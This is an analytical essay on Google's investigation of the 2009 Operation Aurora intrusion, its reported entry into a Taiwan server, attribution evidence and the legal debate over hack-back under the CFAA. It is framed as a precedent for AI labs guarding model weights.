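# Google's Pursuit of the Operation Aurora Hackers in 2010 as a Precedent for AI Labs

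## The 2009 intrusion into Google

Operation Aurora was a series of intrusions in 2009 into the computer networks of Google and dozens of other companies, most of them American. The security firm McAfee named it after a folder name that its researchers found in the malware. Google discovered the break-in in mid-December. On January 12, 2010, it announced that the attack had come from China and that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine. Companies that lost data this way rarely admitted it in public, let alone named a country. Google had also gone looking for the thieves, who were suspected of having state backing, and reportedly got into a server in Taiwan that they were using. People still cite the case when they argue about what a hacked company may do.

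A counter-investigation is a victim's own effort to identify its attackers, whether or not that effort leaves the victim's network. Hack-back means entering or disrupting an attacker's computer without authorization in response to an intrusion. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) point out in *Cyber Offense* that the term "hack back" has broadened to include decoys on the victim's own network and undercover work in criminal forums. The narrow sense matters most for Google's case because a company runs little legal risk when it studies its own machines but considerable risk when it enters someone else's server.

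*White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) describes a memorandum that President Trump signed on August 12, 2026. Under it, the departments of Justice and Homeland Security are to vet private American companies for surveillance and disruption operations against foreign criminal groups. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have their own reason to follow the debate over such operations, because their main asset, the model weights, is easy to copy. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer.

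### The break-in

*Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010), a New York Times article, gave the fullest early account of the intrusion, based on a single unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation. An employee in China clicked a link in an instant message and landed on a web page that the intruders had rigged, which gave them access to the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and eventually the repository where the team kept its source code. According to Markoff's source, the intrusion took less than two days.

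The rigged page exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser that was not yet publicly known. Krebs on Security (2010) reported two days after Google's announcement that McAfee had identified the flaw, though George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, warned that the attackers might have had other ways in. The security firm iDefense, which was helping some of the victims, had at first blamed e-mailed PDF files, according to CBS News' *Do Clues Point to Global Hack Conspiracy?*. SC Magazine's *Google hackers wanted to know which Chinese intel operatives were being watched* still repeated the PDF explanation in 2013.

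Markoff wrote that the intruders seemed to know the names of the developers they needed, and may have found them through Moma, an internal Google directory to which they had access. *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show* (Zetter, 2010), published in Wired, reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, McAfee's vice president of threat research, said the firm had never seen such a sophisticated attack on commercial companies outside the defense industry. McAfee sells protection against such attacks, so his remark deserves some skepticism. But finding an unknown browser flaw takes skilled engineers, and picking targets by name takes advance intelligence. *The Dragon and the Computer* (Shakarian, Shakarian and Ruef, 2013) treats the two together as only a hint that a large organization, and possibly a state, was behind the attack.

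The intruders used machines outside China to run the operation and move the stolen data. A command-and-control server is a computer through which intruders direct the machines they have broken into and collect stolen data. Intruders often hijack one or rent it under a false name. According to iDefense, the Aurora intruders had command-and-control servers in Taiwan and stored what they stole at Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas. Markoff's source also said that Google's code went to Rackspace, and that its route from there was unknown. Zetter (2010), in *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others*, wrote that the stolen data went to internet addresses in Taiwan. These accounts are consistent if the data passed through Texas on its way to Taiwan, but nobody has published the full route.

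Rackspace, a web host in Texas, was a bystander. In a statement quoted in CRN's *Rackspace Server Also Hit In Google Attack*, the company acknowledged that intruders had compromised one of its servers, said it had lost no customer data and described itself as "a very small part of this situation." Attackers routinely use bystanders' machines, which is the main practical objection to hacking back. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* lists first among the dangers that a counterattacker might hit an innocent party, because hackers work through commercial cloud providers and hijacked home routers without the owners' knowledge. An Aurora victim that struck back at the machine holding its stolen files could have hit Rackspace.

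The discovery stopped ordinary security work at Google. Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022) dates it to December 14, 2009, when Heather Adkins and other security staff noticed unusual activity. The response started in a conference room and grew to occupy a whole building. Specialists flew in from other offices and pulled hard drives from all over the campus to examine them. Google removed the intruders only by cutting every employee off the network and resetting every password. Policy lawyers worked in the same building as the engineers, according to an excerpt from the journalist Steven Levy's book *In the Plex* published in Fortune (2011).

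### What the intruders took

In *A new approach to China* (2010), the blog post that made the intrusion public, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, confirmed the theft of "intellectual property" but gave no further detail about what was taken. Three months later, Markoff's source said it included source code for Gaia, the password system that lets people use nearly all of Google's services with a single sign-in. Google declined to comment on the report, so the claim rests on one unnamed person, though most later accounts repeat it as fact.

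The intruders do not seem to have taken users' passwords, but the source code was still valuable because someone who can read a login system's code can search it for mistakes that its engineers missed. Kurtz called a repository that lists unrepaired bugs "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow." Worse, the intruders may have meant to plant a backdoor in Gaia and let Google install it in its data centers around the world. Independent specialists told Markoff that this would have been remarkably hard, especially because Google learned of the theft quickly. Google tightened security around the system and kept using it. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* judged that some risk would remain unless Google completely rewrote Gaia, and thought a rewrite very unlikely.

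Many companies had left such repositories poorly guarded. Shakarian and colleagues write that administrators had assumed the network's outer defenses would keep outsiders away from them. An attacker who compromised one employee's computer could get past those defenses. The comparison with an AI lab holds up to a point. Gaia's code gave a thief a guide to possible weaknesses in a service that Google still ran and could repair, whereas stolen model weights are a working copy of the model that the developer cannot change.

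The intruders also got into e-mail, but accounts of what they took conflict. Google wrote that they appeared to have got into only two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date of creation, but not the text of any message. Levy writes that the hackers dug into the accounts of Chinese dissidents and took their contacts, their plans and "their most private information."

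A second finding in Google's post may explain the difference. While investigating, Google discovered that outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. It treated these cases as separate from the attack on its own network. It thought the most likely causes were malware on the users' computers and phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up a password. For *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, Helft and Markoff (2010) interviewed one of these users, Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old Stanford student and Tibetan activist. Google examined her laptop with her permission and found no malware, but confirmed that someone had entered her account. Levy may have treated the two findings as one, or may have learned more than Google published. The excerpt names no source for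 the passage.

### How many companies

Google said the attack had targeted "at least twenty other large companies", in fields from finance to chemicals, and that it was notifying them. Reporters soon gave higher figures. Claburn (2010), in *Google Attack Used Internet Explorer Flaw*, wrote of Google and 33 others, and Helft and Markoff wrote of at least 34 corporations. Both match the count that iDefense gave CBS News, which was 34 including Google. That security firm may be the source of all these numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The figures count targets, and Eli Jellenc of iDefense said that the attack had succeeded in many of the cases, which implies that it failed in some.

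Few of the companies came forward. Adobe disclosed an attack minutes after Google did, and by early February only Adobe and Rackspace had joined Google in publicly disclosing attacks, according to the Associated Press report *Google complaint highlights China-based hacking* (McDonald, 2010). McDonald suggested that victims may keep quiet for fear of losing their customers' trust. Because so few companies spoke publicly, any list of victims is uncertain. Shakarian and colleagues include Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical, but a person with knowledge of the matter had told Helft and Markoff that Yahoo did not think it had suffered the same attack as Google.

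These intrusions may also not all have been part of one operation. Adobe said at first that it did not know whether its case was linked to Google's. People who worked on the other investigations told Markoff that the break-ins had much in common but differed in important ways, including the software the intruders used. At one well-known Silicon Valley company, traces of the intruders went back more than two years.

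### What the intruders wanted

The intruders' best-documented motive was stealing source code. Google confirmed that it had lost intellectual property, and McAfee and iDefense concluded from the attacks on other companies that the intruders were after code repositories. Shakarian and colleagues write that such code could be used to catch up with American industry and to find new flaws to exploit in the next round of spying.

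The public evidence that the intruders were pursuing dissidents comes mostly from Google. The company wrote that it had "evidence to suggest" that a primary goal was access to activists' Gmail accounts, and that the intruders had not achieved it. It did not publish the evidence. Drummond later told Levy that this was not a classic hack but "hacking with a purpose." A leaked American diplomatic cable supports Google's account. According to Weintraub's summary in *Wikileaks* (2010), a Chinese contact of the US embassy described a government-sponsored operation against enemies of the Chinese state, including members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement living abroad. This is a single secondhand report, but it came from outside Google.

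A third motive surfaced in May 2013, based on accounts from unnamed current and former US officials. They told the Washington Post that the intruders had reached a Google database with years of information about court orders for surveillance, as Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* recounts. American courts can order Google to hand over the e-mail of suspected foreign agents. From a list of those orders, Beijing would learn which of its spies the Americans had noticed, and would have time to destroy evidence or get people out of the country. The officials did not know how much the intruders had learned. Google declined to comment.

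Some support came from Dave Aucsmith, who worked at Microsoft and had said that attackers looked for the Microsoft accounts on which the company had wiretap orders. In remarks that Datamation reprinted, he called this "brilliant counter-intelligence," because breaking into a company that receives such orders is presumably easier than breaking into the FBI. Microsoft weakened that support by disputing the report and stating that the Aurora attacks had not breached its network. The statement rules out a breach by the Aurora intruders but leaves open whether someone else had tried what Aucsmith described.

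If the officials were right, Google's public account in 2010 left out the loss that mattered most to the US government. The Post also reported that Google told the FBI about the database soon after discovering the breach, but refused to let an FBI supervisor who worked on Chinese espionage investigate at its headquarters. Chris Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the public had waited three years to hear about the database. Some of the stolen secrets may have been the government's, which complicates any judgment of Google as a private victim acting in its own defense.

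Motive matters so much in this case because it has had to substitute for proof of who was responsible. Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Investigators may trace an attack to a country, or even to a building, without learning who ordered it. In 2010 Google claimed "conclusive evidence" that the attacks came from China but declined to say whether the government was involved. By 2022, Google was calling Aurora a "nation-state attack" in *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*. Security specialists gave McDonald the technical reason for the early caution. Even after tracing an attack to a particular computer, experts need to examine that computer, which usually belongs to somebody else, to be sure that it had not been hijacked from elsewhere.

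## How Google traced the attackers to a server in Taiwan

Google's engineers apparently examined one of the computers that the intruders had used. Two days after the company's announcement, *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (Sanger and Markoff, 2010) reported in the New York Times that Google had begun "a secret counteroffensive" in December and had got into a machine in Taiwan from which it believed the attacks had come. Most later accounts rely on that article or on a former intelligence official who spoke to the journalist Shane Harris. These two sources make it likely that Google got into the server, but nobody has publicly explained how.

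### The trail out of Google's network

The investigation began on Google's own machines. Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, an excerpt from a 2021 book by the journalist Nicole Perlroth, has the most detail on this stage and draws on interviews with several of the people involved. Google had just installed new alarms across its network, and they went off constantly, usually because of harmless activity by employees. One Monday afternoon in mid-December, an intern noticed an alarm that turned out to be real. Over the next two days, engineers in California and Zurich followed the intruder from machine to machine. The activity stopped in the afternoon, California time, and resumed in the evening, which suggested someone in another time zone. Evening in California is morning in both China and Taiwan, so the timing could not show which of the two the intruder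 was in.

Google then called in Mandiant, a Virginia firm that investigates break-ins. Its staff went through Google's logs and chat records and found that several employees in the Beijing office had clicked a link sent with the message "Go Kill Yourself." The link led to a website in Taiwan. McAfee found that the program the site installed connected to the attackers' command-and-control servers, which were also in Taiwan, according to *Google Hackers Stole Source Code of Global Password System* (2010). Google could have traced the attack this far without accessing anyone else's machine, because an infected computer has to contact its controllers and the victim can see the destination in its own traffic records.

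The Washington Times (2010) also reported that investigators traced an intruder to Taiwan, but it gave a different account of how the investigation began. In its version, a Chinese human rights activist in New York alerted Google that a stranger was using his e-mail account. That is hard to reconcile with an alarm on the internal network. Google regarded the break-ins to activists' accounts as separate from the attack on its systems, so the newspaper may have merged two stories.

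The Wall Street Journal reported that the attackers had used at least six internet addresses in Taiwan. The Chinese-language blog post *《华尔街日报》披露若干Google被攻击的详情* (2010) copies a passage in which James Mulvenon of Defense Group, a national-security firm, told the Journal that Chinese hackers commonly used Taiwanese addresses to hide their location. *Google attacks used addresses based in Taiwan* (Chao, 2010) reports that the Journal traced five of the addresses to Era Digital Media, an internet entertainment company, and one to Syspower, which makes financial software. Era's representatives told Chao that they were not aware of the matter.

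No account identifies the machine that Google entered or places it at one of those six addresses, so its owner is unknown. Even the address might not reveal the owner, because the company that holds an internet address often rents it to a customer. The owner may well have been a bystander like Rackspace.

### How Google got in

Sanger and Markoff first wrote that Google "managed to gain access" to the computer, which could mean that Google broke in or that the owner cooperated. Later in the article, they described the operation as "taking over the Taiwan server," which is much harder to read as access with the owner's consent. That phrase appears in a passage about their interviews with Google engineers, who presumably discussed the operation with them, although the wording may be the reporters' own.

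The article gives no source for the entry itself. It attributes the account of what the engineers found inside to a government consultant who had spoken with the investigators. NDTV's *The unproved charge in Google's China stance* (2010), a variant of the same article, omits the consultant and presents the findings as fact. This variant was probably an earlier edition. If so, someone at the Times later decided to tell readers that the findings came secondhand.

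Harris is blunter in *Google's secret NSA alliance*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *@War*, where he quotes a former senior intelligence official as saying, "Google broke in to the server." Harris says the official was familiar with the company's response, but that it is still unclear how Google's investigators gained access. A senior official was in a good position to know about the break-in because American intelligence agencies had received Google's findings. The rest of Harris's account closely follows the Times article, so the official's statement is its only new evidence that Google broke in.

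*Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a study by George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, uses the episode as a case study of active defense, the range of measures between ordinary security and hack-back. It is more cautious than Harris, stating that "it remains unclear how exactly Google traced and entered the Taiwanese server." It also qualifies the claim that Google lacked authorization with "as has been reported." Mulvenon, who had followed the case from the start, sat on the task force behind the study. But the case study draws on published information, so it cannot corroborate the earlier accounts.

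The center added one technical detail, Google's "apparent use of a beaconing technology." A beacon is code hidden in a file. If a thief moves the file to another network, the beacon contacts the owner and may send back the address and layout of the computers it passes through. A beacon could have led Google to the server, but engineers could not have used it to look around inside and see what had happened to other companies. None of the other accounts mentions a beacon.

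Most likely, Google or someone working for it entered the server without asking. Gadi Evron, who wrote a blog post about the affair that January, allowed that Google might have worked through the Taiwanese authorities, or that someone else might have entered the server on its behalf. Chao's reporting makes cooperation with the authorities unlikely. Lee Hsiang-chen, who ran the internet crime unit of Taiwan's police, said in mid-January that his department had not yet received information about the addresses. Google had already been inside the server by then, and Lee would presumably have heard if it had gone through the police. If the server was Era's, the company's ignorance of the matter is some evidence that the owner did not give permission, but only weak evidence, because a company's spokespeople do not always know what its technicians have agreed to.

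### What Google has said about it

Menscher (2010), a Google security engineer, answered Evron in *Anyone see a game changer here?* on a mailing list for network operators. He accused Evron of treating some reports as fact when they were based on "leaks from people tangential to an investigation." Evron replied that he had only set out the possibilities, and asked for better information. Menscher said that nobody who knew anything would talk, because a criminal investigation was under way.

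This was neither a confirmation nor a denial, and it is hard to reconcile with the Times article, because engineers who had taken over the server, or worked alongside those who had, would hardly be tangential to the investigation. Menscher may have been referring to the consultant, or may not have known that colleagues had given interviews.

Google has avoided the subject in its official statements. Its announcement of January 12 did not mention a server in Taiwan, and in March the company declined to give the Washington Times details of the attack. In 2022 it released a film series about its security teams, whose first episode is about Aurora. Neither Google's page introducing the series nor the summary in Android Authority, whose reviewer had seen the whole series, mentions the server. The excerpt from Perlroth's book also leaves it out, although Perlroth had talked to Google's security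 chiefs.

Google seems never to have confirmed or denied on the record that it entered the server. A company that may have broken the law has good reason to keep quiet, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

The wording became stronger as other outlets repeated the story. Gizmodo's *Google Hacked the Chinese Hackers Right Back* credited the New York Times but changed "gain access" to "breaking into a computer in Taiwan." The number of articles reporting a break-in is therefore a poor guide to how well established it is.

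### What Google found, and whom it told

According to the consultant, the engineers looked inside the server and saw "evidence of the aftermath of the attacks" on Google and at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and the network equipment maker Juniper Networks. Harris writes that the intruders sent data taken from Google's systems to this server. A machine that collects stolen files from many victims would hold traces of all of them. Neither account specifies whether the engineers saw the stolen files, a list of infected computers or only records of connections.

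The number 33 is a little suspicious because it matches iDefense's count rather than the lower one Google announced after its engineers had looked inside the server. Google may have counted only confirmed victims, or the consultant may have taken the number from iDefense. If the consultant did, the server may have revealed fewer victims than the Times reported.

According to Sanger and Markoff, Google entered the server before it contacted the US government. They write that the breadth of the attack led the engineers to alert intelligence and law enforcement officials, who then worked with them to gather evidence about who was behind it. Harris gives the same order but says that Google was looking from the start for concrete evidence to give the authorities. If the order is right, Google did not have the government's approval when it entered the server.

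Neither account dates the steps, but they must all have taken place in the roughly four weeks between the discovery and the announcement. Google must have entered the server before sharing what it found there, but the evidence is weaker that officials knew nothing of the breach before then. The Washington Post later reported that Google told the FBI about its surveillance database soon after finding the breach, so there may have been some earlier contact.

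Nobody has reported that Google deleted or altered anything on the server. Harris states that Google did not destroy what it found, and passed the information to the other targeted companies and the US government. The center noted that Google's countermeasures had no identifiable victim, though an owner who never learned of the visit would have had no reason to complain. Deleting the stolen code would probably have achieved little, since capable intruders are likely to copy stolen data elsewhere as soon as they have it, as the center warns in its general advice to companies.

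### Why the server did not settle who was responsible

The evidence that the attack came from mainland China is fairly good. The claim that the Chinese state was behind it is plausible, but the best evidence for it is secret, and published accounts differ on which part of the state gave the orders.

An investigator who gets into a command-and-control server may find the address from which somebody logged in to control it. That address may belong to another hijacked machine, whose records lead to another. iDefense found that command-and-control servers for the attack also pointed to addresses owned by Linode, an American hosting company, according to Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property*. An investigator who relied only on the servers' locations could have blamed the United States.

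Lee told Chao that mainland hackers routed attacks through Taiwan because its connections were fast, its operators were careless about security and its people spoke the same language. The server's location was therefore consistent with an attack from the mainland, but it would have suited a Taiwanese hacker just as well. Consultants told McDonald that many computers in China were easy to hijack, so even tracing the attack to a computer there would have left some doubt. Confirming the source would have required China's cooperation.

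A Google executive nevertheless told Sanger and Markoff that it took only "a few seconds" to determine that the attack really came from the mainland, but did not explain how. The engineers doubted that anyone but a government could have organized such a broad attack, but they conceded that even the Taiwan operation had not given them conclusive proof.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had no doubt that the Chinese government was responsible, mainly because he thought no other government cared so much about Tibet. Asked in effect whether the case would stand up in court, he answered "No." Few organizations had the skill for such an attack and fewer still had an interest in Tibetan activists, which gives his view some support. But skill and motive would also fit patriotic hackers whom Beijing tolerated but did not direct.

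### The evidence that came later

The malware yielded technical clues within days, but they were weak. Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks found that it used an unusual method of checking for transmission errors. According to *Security researcher IDs China link in Google hack* (Dissent, 2010), the source code for this method seemed to exist only on Chinese websites. Stewart concluded that the malware's author read Chinese, but most people in Taiwan do too, and the finding could not show whom the author worked for.

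iDefense went much further. It attributed the attack to "agents of the Chinese state or proxies thereof," as quoted in *China's govt behind cyberattacks* (2010), on the basis of the addresses the attackers used and the server that received the stolen data. Without the underlying data, readers had to take the firm's word for the connection between those machines and the state. The word "proxies" also covers almost anyone who might do Beijing a favor.

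In February investigators traced some of the attacks to computers at two Chinese schools, Shanghai Jiaotong University and Lanxiang Vocational School. This was better evidence of a mainland origin than anything Google had published. Until shortly before then, according to a news report republished by the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation, investigators had traced the attacks only to servers in Taiwan. The "powerful evidence" that Google and US officials had reportedly assembled in January may therefore have been based more on inference than on an actual trace.

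Both schools denied involvement. Their denials are weak evidence, because a school may not know what a student or an outsider does on its network. For the same reason, the trace does not show that the schools were involved. The amount of news coverage adds little evidence, because according to a count that Transcend republished, only seven stories on the subject, or six percent, relied mainly on original reporting, while many newsrooms called the schools and got the same denial.

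Gary Elliott, a Virginia security specialist, told the Washington Times that a well-known hacker taught at Jiaotong University while working for the Shanghai police. Elliott presented this as a question that security circles were asking. It shows that someone at the university could also work for the government, but not that this hacker took part in the attacks.

The first official support came in March, when an unnamed Obama administration official told the Washington Times that the US government could link the attack to Chinese government organs "with some confidence." The official gave no details, saying they would make future attacks harder to identify. American agencies could draw on intercepted communications and informants, which no security firm had, and Kurtz of McAfee acknowledged in the same article that attributing attacks to China was difficult outside government circles. The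 official's statement is therefore better evidence than any of the private findings, although outsiders cannot check it and "some confidence" is unusually modest for such an accusation.

The leaked embassy cable, published in November 2010, is the only evidence that implicates the top of the Chinese government. Boulton (2010), in *Chinese Government Ordered Hack on Google Servers*, quotes the New York Times's summary, in which a Chinese contact told the embassy in January that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had directed the intrusion. The article's headline and opening present the government's responsibility as fact, but the cable is weak evidence for such a large claim. Nobody has described the contact's access to the Politburo, and the conversation took place in the same month that newspapers around the world were reporting Google's accusation. The summary also refers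 to Google's systems in China, whereas the source code came from developers in California. This may just be loose wording, since the intruders got in through the China office.

Google did not discuss the cable. A spokesperson told Boulton that the company had not "been speculating as to the parties responsible" since January.

In 2012 Symantec, a security firm, gave the name "Elderwood" to a group that it held responsible for Aurora and for later attacks on many other companies. It took the name from a variable in the attackers' code. Security firms create such labels by matching tools and methods across break-ins. The match is reasonably good evidence that an established team with money and time carried out Aurora, which fits a state sponsor but does not show who the sponsor was.

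Harris reported the most specific official finding, which was that US government analysts had concluded that a unit of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, directed the intrusion. He also reported that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin attended a classified briefing about the campaign. If Harris is right, the analysts' conclusion is the strongest evidence of state responsibility, because they could combine Google's data with their own intelligence. But he does not name the unit, and the analysts' reasoning has never become public.

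Perlroth instead writes that the intruders belonged to a group contracted by the Chinese government, which Mandiant had encountered before and which the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, tracked as Legion Yankee. She explains that army departments conducted most Chinese hacking campaigns, but that officials at the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, increasingly assigned high-profile targets such as dissidents to freelance hackers at universities and internet companies. Beijing could then claim that it had no control over the hackers.

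Contractors of this kind would explain both the trail to the schools and the interest in activists' e-mail. They are harder to reconcile with an army unit, unless the army was directing them. Or the analysts and Perlroth's sources may have had different intruders in mind, since the break-ins may not all have belonged to one operation.

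## Whether entering the server was legal

If Google entered the Taiwan server without the owner's permission, it probably violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), even if it only read what it found. This US federal law makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, and Congress wrote no exception for victims trying to find out who hacked them. Some lawyers think courts should recognize one anyway. Nobody prosecuted Google, so no judge had to decide whether they are right.

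### The elements of the offense

The offense that best fits the reported facts is in section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer." The only substantive amendment since 2008 added voting machines to the computers it protects, so the relevant wording was the same in December 2009.

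Intent would be easy to prove. Nothing suggests that Google's engineers entered the server by accident, and a good motive would not make their access unintentional.

The server's location abroad would not have helped Google either. Before 2001, according to the Justice Department manual *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, the law did not explicitly cover attackers in the United States who broke into computers abroad. Congress then amended it so that a protected computer includes a foreign one if its use affects American commerce or communication. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) notes that courts extend the term to any computer connected to the internet. A server that collected files from American companies easily qualifies.

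Google also seems to have obtained information from the server, since it reportedly told other companies and the US government what it had found there.

The remaining question is whether Google had authorization, a term the CFAA does not define. A computer's owner can give permission, sometimes in advance by contract. The security firm Sophos later relied on its products' licence terms for such permission. There is no sign that Google had a similar agreement with the owner of the Taiwan server.

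Google might have had a defense if the intruders had left the server open to the public. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California held that "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. Under that reading, a person breaks the law by getting around a barrier such as a password. But a federal court in Utah held in 2021, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, that a jury could find a lack of authorization where someone had guessed the addresses of pages that had no password but were obviously sensitive. Google's method is unknown, so this defense remains possible, but the New York Times reported that its engineers took over the server, which presumably involved more than opening a public page.

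The CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized" work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Google probably could not have claimed that exemption if, as reported, it entered the server before contacting the government. Hiring an outside firm to enter the server would not have removed the legal risk, because the law also punishes conspiracy.

A first offense of this kind carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. There are no reports that Google copied other companies' source code from the server, but if it had, a prosecutor could have argued that the code was worth more than $5,000.

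### Reading without deleting

A separate set of offenses requires damage, which the U.S. Code defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Google reportedly left the contents of the server as it found them, and reading a file without changing it does not impair it. Deleting the stolen code would have counted as damage, and an intruder who deliberately causes serious damage faces up to ten years in prison.

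Even a careful person may change something when entering a server, for example by creating an account or resetting a password. Whether Google did so is unknown. Google probably avoided the more serious charge of causing damage by showing restraint, but that restraint would not have been a defense to the access offense, which does not require damage.

The owner might also have had grounds for a civil suit. The CFAA lets a victim sue over "loss", which includes the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion, if the total reaches $5,000 within a year. An owner who found traces of Google's entry and hired specialists to examine the machine could have met that requirement even if every file was intact. But the owner would have had difficulty showing how much of the bill was due to Google, since the original intruders had used the same machine.

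Harris compares Google to a homeowner who follows a robber back to his house, which no law forbids. The comparison fits the first part of the investigation, when Google used its own records to trace the stolen data to an address in Taiwan, but it doesn't cover entering the server. The law professor Orin Kerr, a former computer crimes prosecutor, points out in Steptoe's *The Hackback Debate* (2012) that an owner has no right to break into a house to recover stolen property. Burglary defendants often say they were only fetching their own things, and so admit that they trespassed. Google's position may have been weaker still, because the server could have belonged to a bystander rather than the hackers.

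### The debate over a victim's right to enter

Kerr made that point in a 2012 debate on a legal blog with Stewart Baker, a lawyer who had held posts at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. Steptoe, the law firm where Baker was a partner, later republished the debate. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in the Justice Department, called it illuminating in *Do Hack-Backs Violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act?* (2012). He had always thought that the CFAA prohibited hacking back in self-defense.

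Baker's first argument, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, was that the law is too vague to convict a victim. Congress never specified who can authorize access to a computer. Even if the thief owns the machine, the victim owns the stolen data on it and can claim a right to follow that data wherever the thief takes it. American courts resolve serious ambiguity in criminal laws in favor of the defendant, so Baker thought a successful prosecution nearly impossible.

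Baker extended the argument to command-and-control servers that belong to innocent people. The owner of such a server has already lost control of it, and the hacking victim often cannot tell in advance whose it is. Baker would let victims look around the server enough to learn who controls it, identify other victims and trace the attacker one step further back. This closely matches what Google reportedly did. His one firm limit was that "all bets are off" if the victim damages a third party's machine.

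Kerr thought Baker's theory was obviously wrong. In his view the CFAA is a trespass law, so the person who owns or runs a computer decides who may access it. The statute forbids unauthorized access to a computer and treats information separately, as an additional element of some offenses. If a neighbor has your baseball glove, Kerr wrote, you cannot authorize yourself to break into everything the neighbor owns to get it back. He also warned that Baker's theory would let copyright holders search the computers of anyone they suspected of piracy.

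Baker, in *The Legality of Counterhacking*, found some support for counterhacking in the text of the CFAA. The law separately covers people who exceed their authorized access by obtaining or altering information they are "not entitled" to obtain or alter. If authorization means entitlement, Baker argued, more than one person can have it, just as demonstrators and police officers are both entitled to be in a public park. Baker suggested that courts could prevent abuse by requiring a victim to have probable cause, forbidding harm to third parties, and distinguishing the copying of a 99-cent song from a foreign spying campaign.

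Kerr replied that Baker was asking judges to write a new law, which is the job of Congress. He also corrected Baker on trespass law, which has no general exemption for rescuers who enter private land. They have to admit the entry and justify it with a defense such as necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Kerr thought necessity was a better argument for Baker, though he called it controversial in federal law. Baker answered that the defense might not exist at all and offered companies little comfort.

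Kerr has the better reading of the statute. Baker conceded that it focuses mainly on rights in the computer, and his remaining argument requires judges to weigh the moral claims of an intruder against those of an owner. The Supreme Court has since made that harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), its first major CFAA case, by describing authorization as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" in which a person either can or cannot access a system. The case did not involve hacking back, and the Court left open what counts as a gate, so the decision weakens Baker's position without ruling it out.

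In another exchange that Steptoe reprinted, Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded the blog, argued instead that a break-in might be a crime under the CFAA and still be excusable as defense of property. The federal assault statute does not mention self-defense, yet courts allow it, because Congress writes criminal laws against a background of defenses that judges developed long ago. Courts have even excused convicted felons, whom federal law bars from having guns, for picking one up to fend off a deadly threat. Volokh saw no reason to assume that Congress had meant to abolish such defenses for computer crimes.

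Kerr doubted that defense of property covers computers. He read a 2006 Supreme Court decision, *Dixon v. United States*, as requiring judges to ask what Congress would have wanted for the particular offense. When Congress rewrote the CFAA in 1986, it exempted government agencies but not victims, and Kerr knew of no evidence that anyone in Congress had heard of hacking back. He found only about 30 federal criminal cases that discussed defense of property, nearly all about physical assaults. Volokh answered that such cases are rare because prosecutors seldom charge someone for punching a thief. He also argued that *Dixon* supported his view, because the Court had presumed in that case that Congress left the traditional rule in place.

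Both men acknowledged that no court had settled the matter. Volokh also recognized that mistakes could be dangerous, because a hijacked computer might belong to a hospital or an emergency call center, and disabling it could kill someone.

Even if Volokh is right, his argument helps Google little. Defense of property permits what is necessary to stop an attack or prevent an imminent one. Google stopped the theft by disconnecting its employees and resetting their passwords. Reading files on a server in Taiwan could help identify the thieves and warn other companies, but it did not by itself keep anyone out of Google's network. Google could have argued that it needed to learn how the intruders worked to be sure of removing them. A judge might have accepted that, but it stretches a defense that may not apply to computers at all.

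### The Justice Department's advice

The Justice Department has long advised companies not to hack back, though its wording on the law has varied. Baker quoted its computer crime manual, which warned that hacking back "may be illegal, regardless of the motive", and took the word "may" as a sign of doubt. In 2015 Leslie Caldwell, who headed the department's Criminal Division, was firmer, calling the practice "generally unlawful" on a plain reading of the CFAA and dismissing the contrary theories as "quite creative" (*Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks at the Georgetown Cybersecurity Law Institute*).

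Caldwell added that the department would advise against hacking back even if it were legal, mainly because it could harm innocent people. A victim who goes after stolen data on a hijacked machine may invade the owner's privacy or damage the owner's property. This is a strong objection in Google's case, since the Taiwan server, like the one at Rackspace, may have belonged to a bystander.

Caldwell also said that private intrusions had disrupted government investigations, sometimes without the intruding company's knowledge. A foreign intelligence service might retaliate with far more force than a company could handle, or its government might mistake the company's action for an American attack. Google faced both risks because of whom it suspected.

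Caldwell's last objection was that hacking back rarely achieves much. She cited a Christian Science Monitor poll in which 82 percent of experts from government, business and privacy groups opposed allowing it. The poll measured opinion rather than results, and Google's case is a partial counterexample to her objection, because the server reportedly held evidence of attacks on many other companies. But Google was looking for information, while Caldwell was also speaking of companies that wanted to punish attackers or delete stolen files, which is harder.

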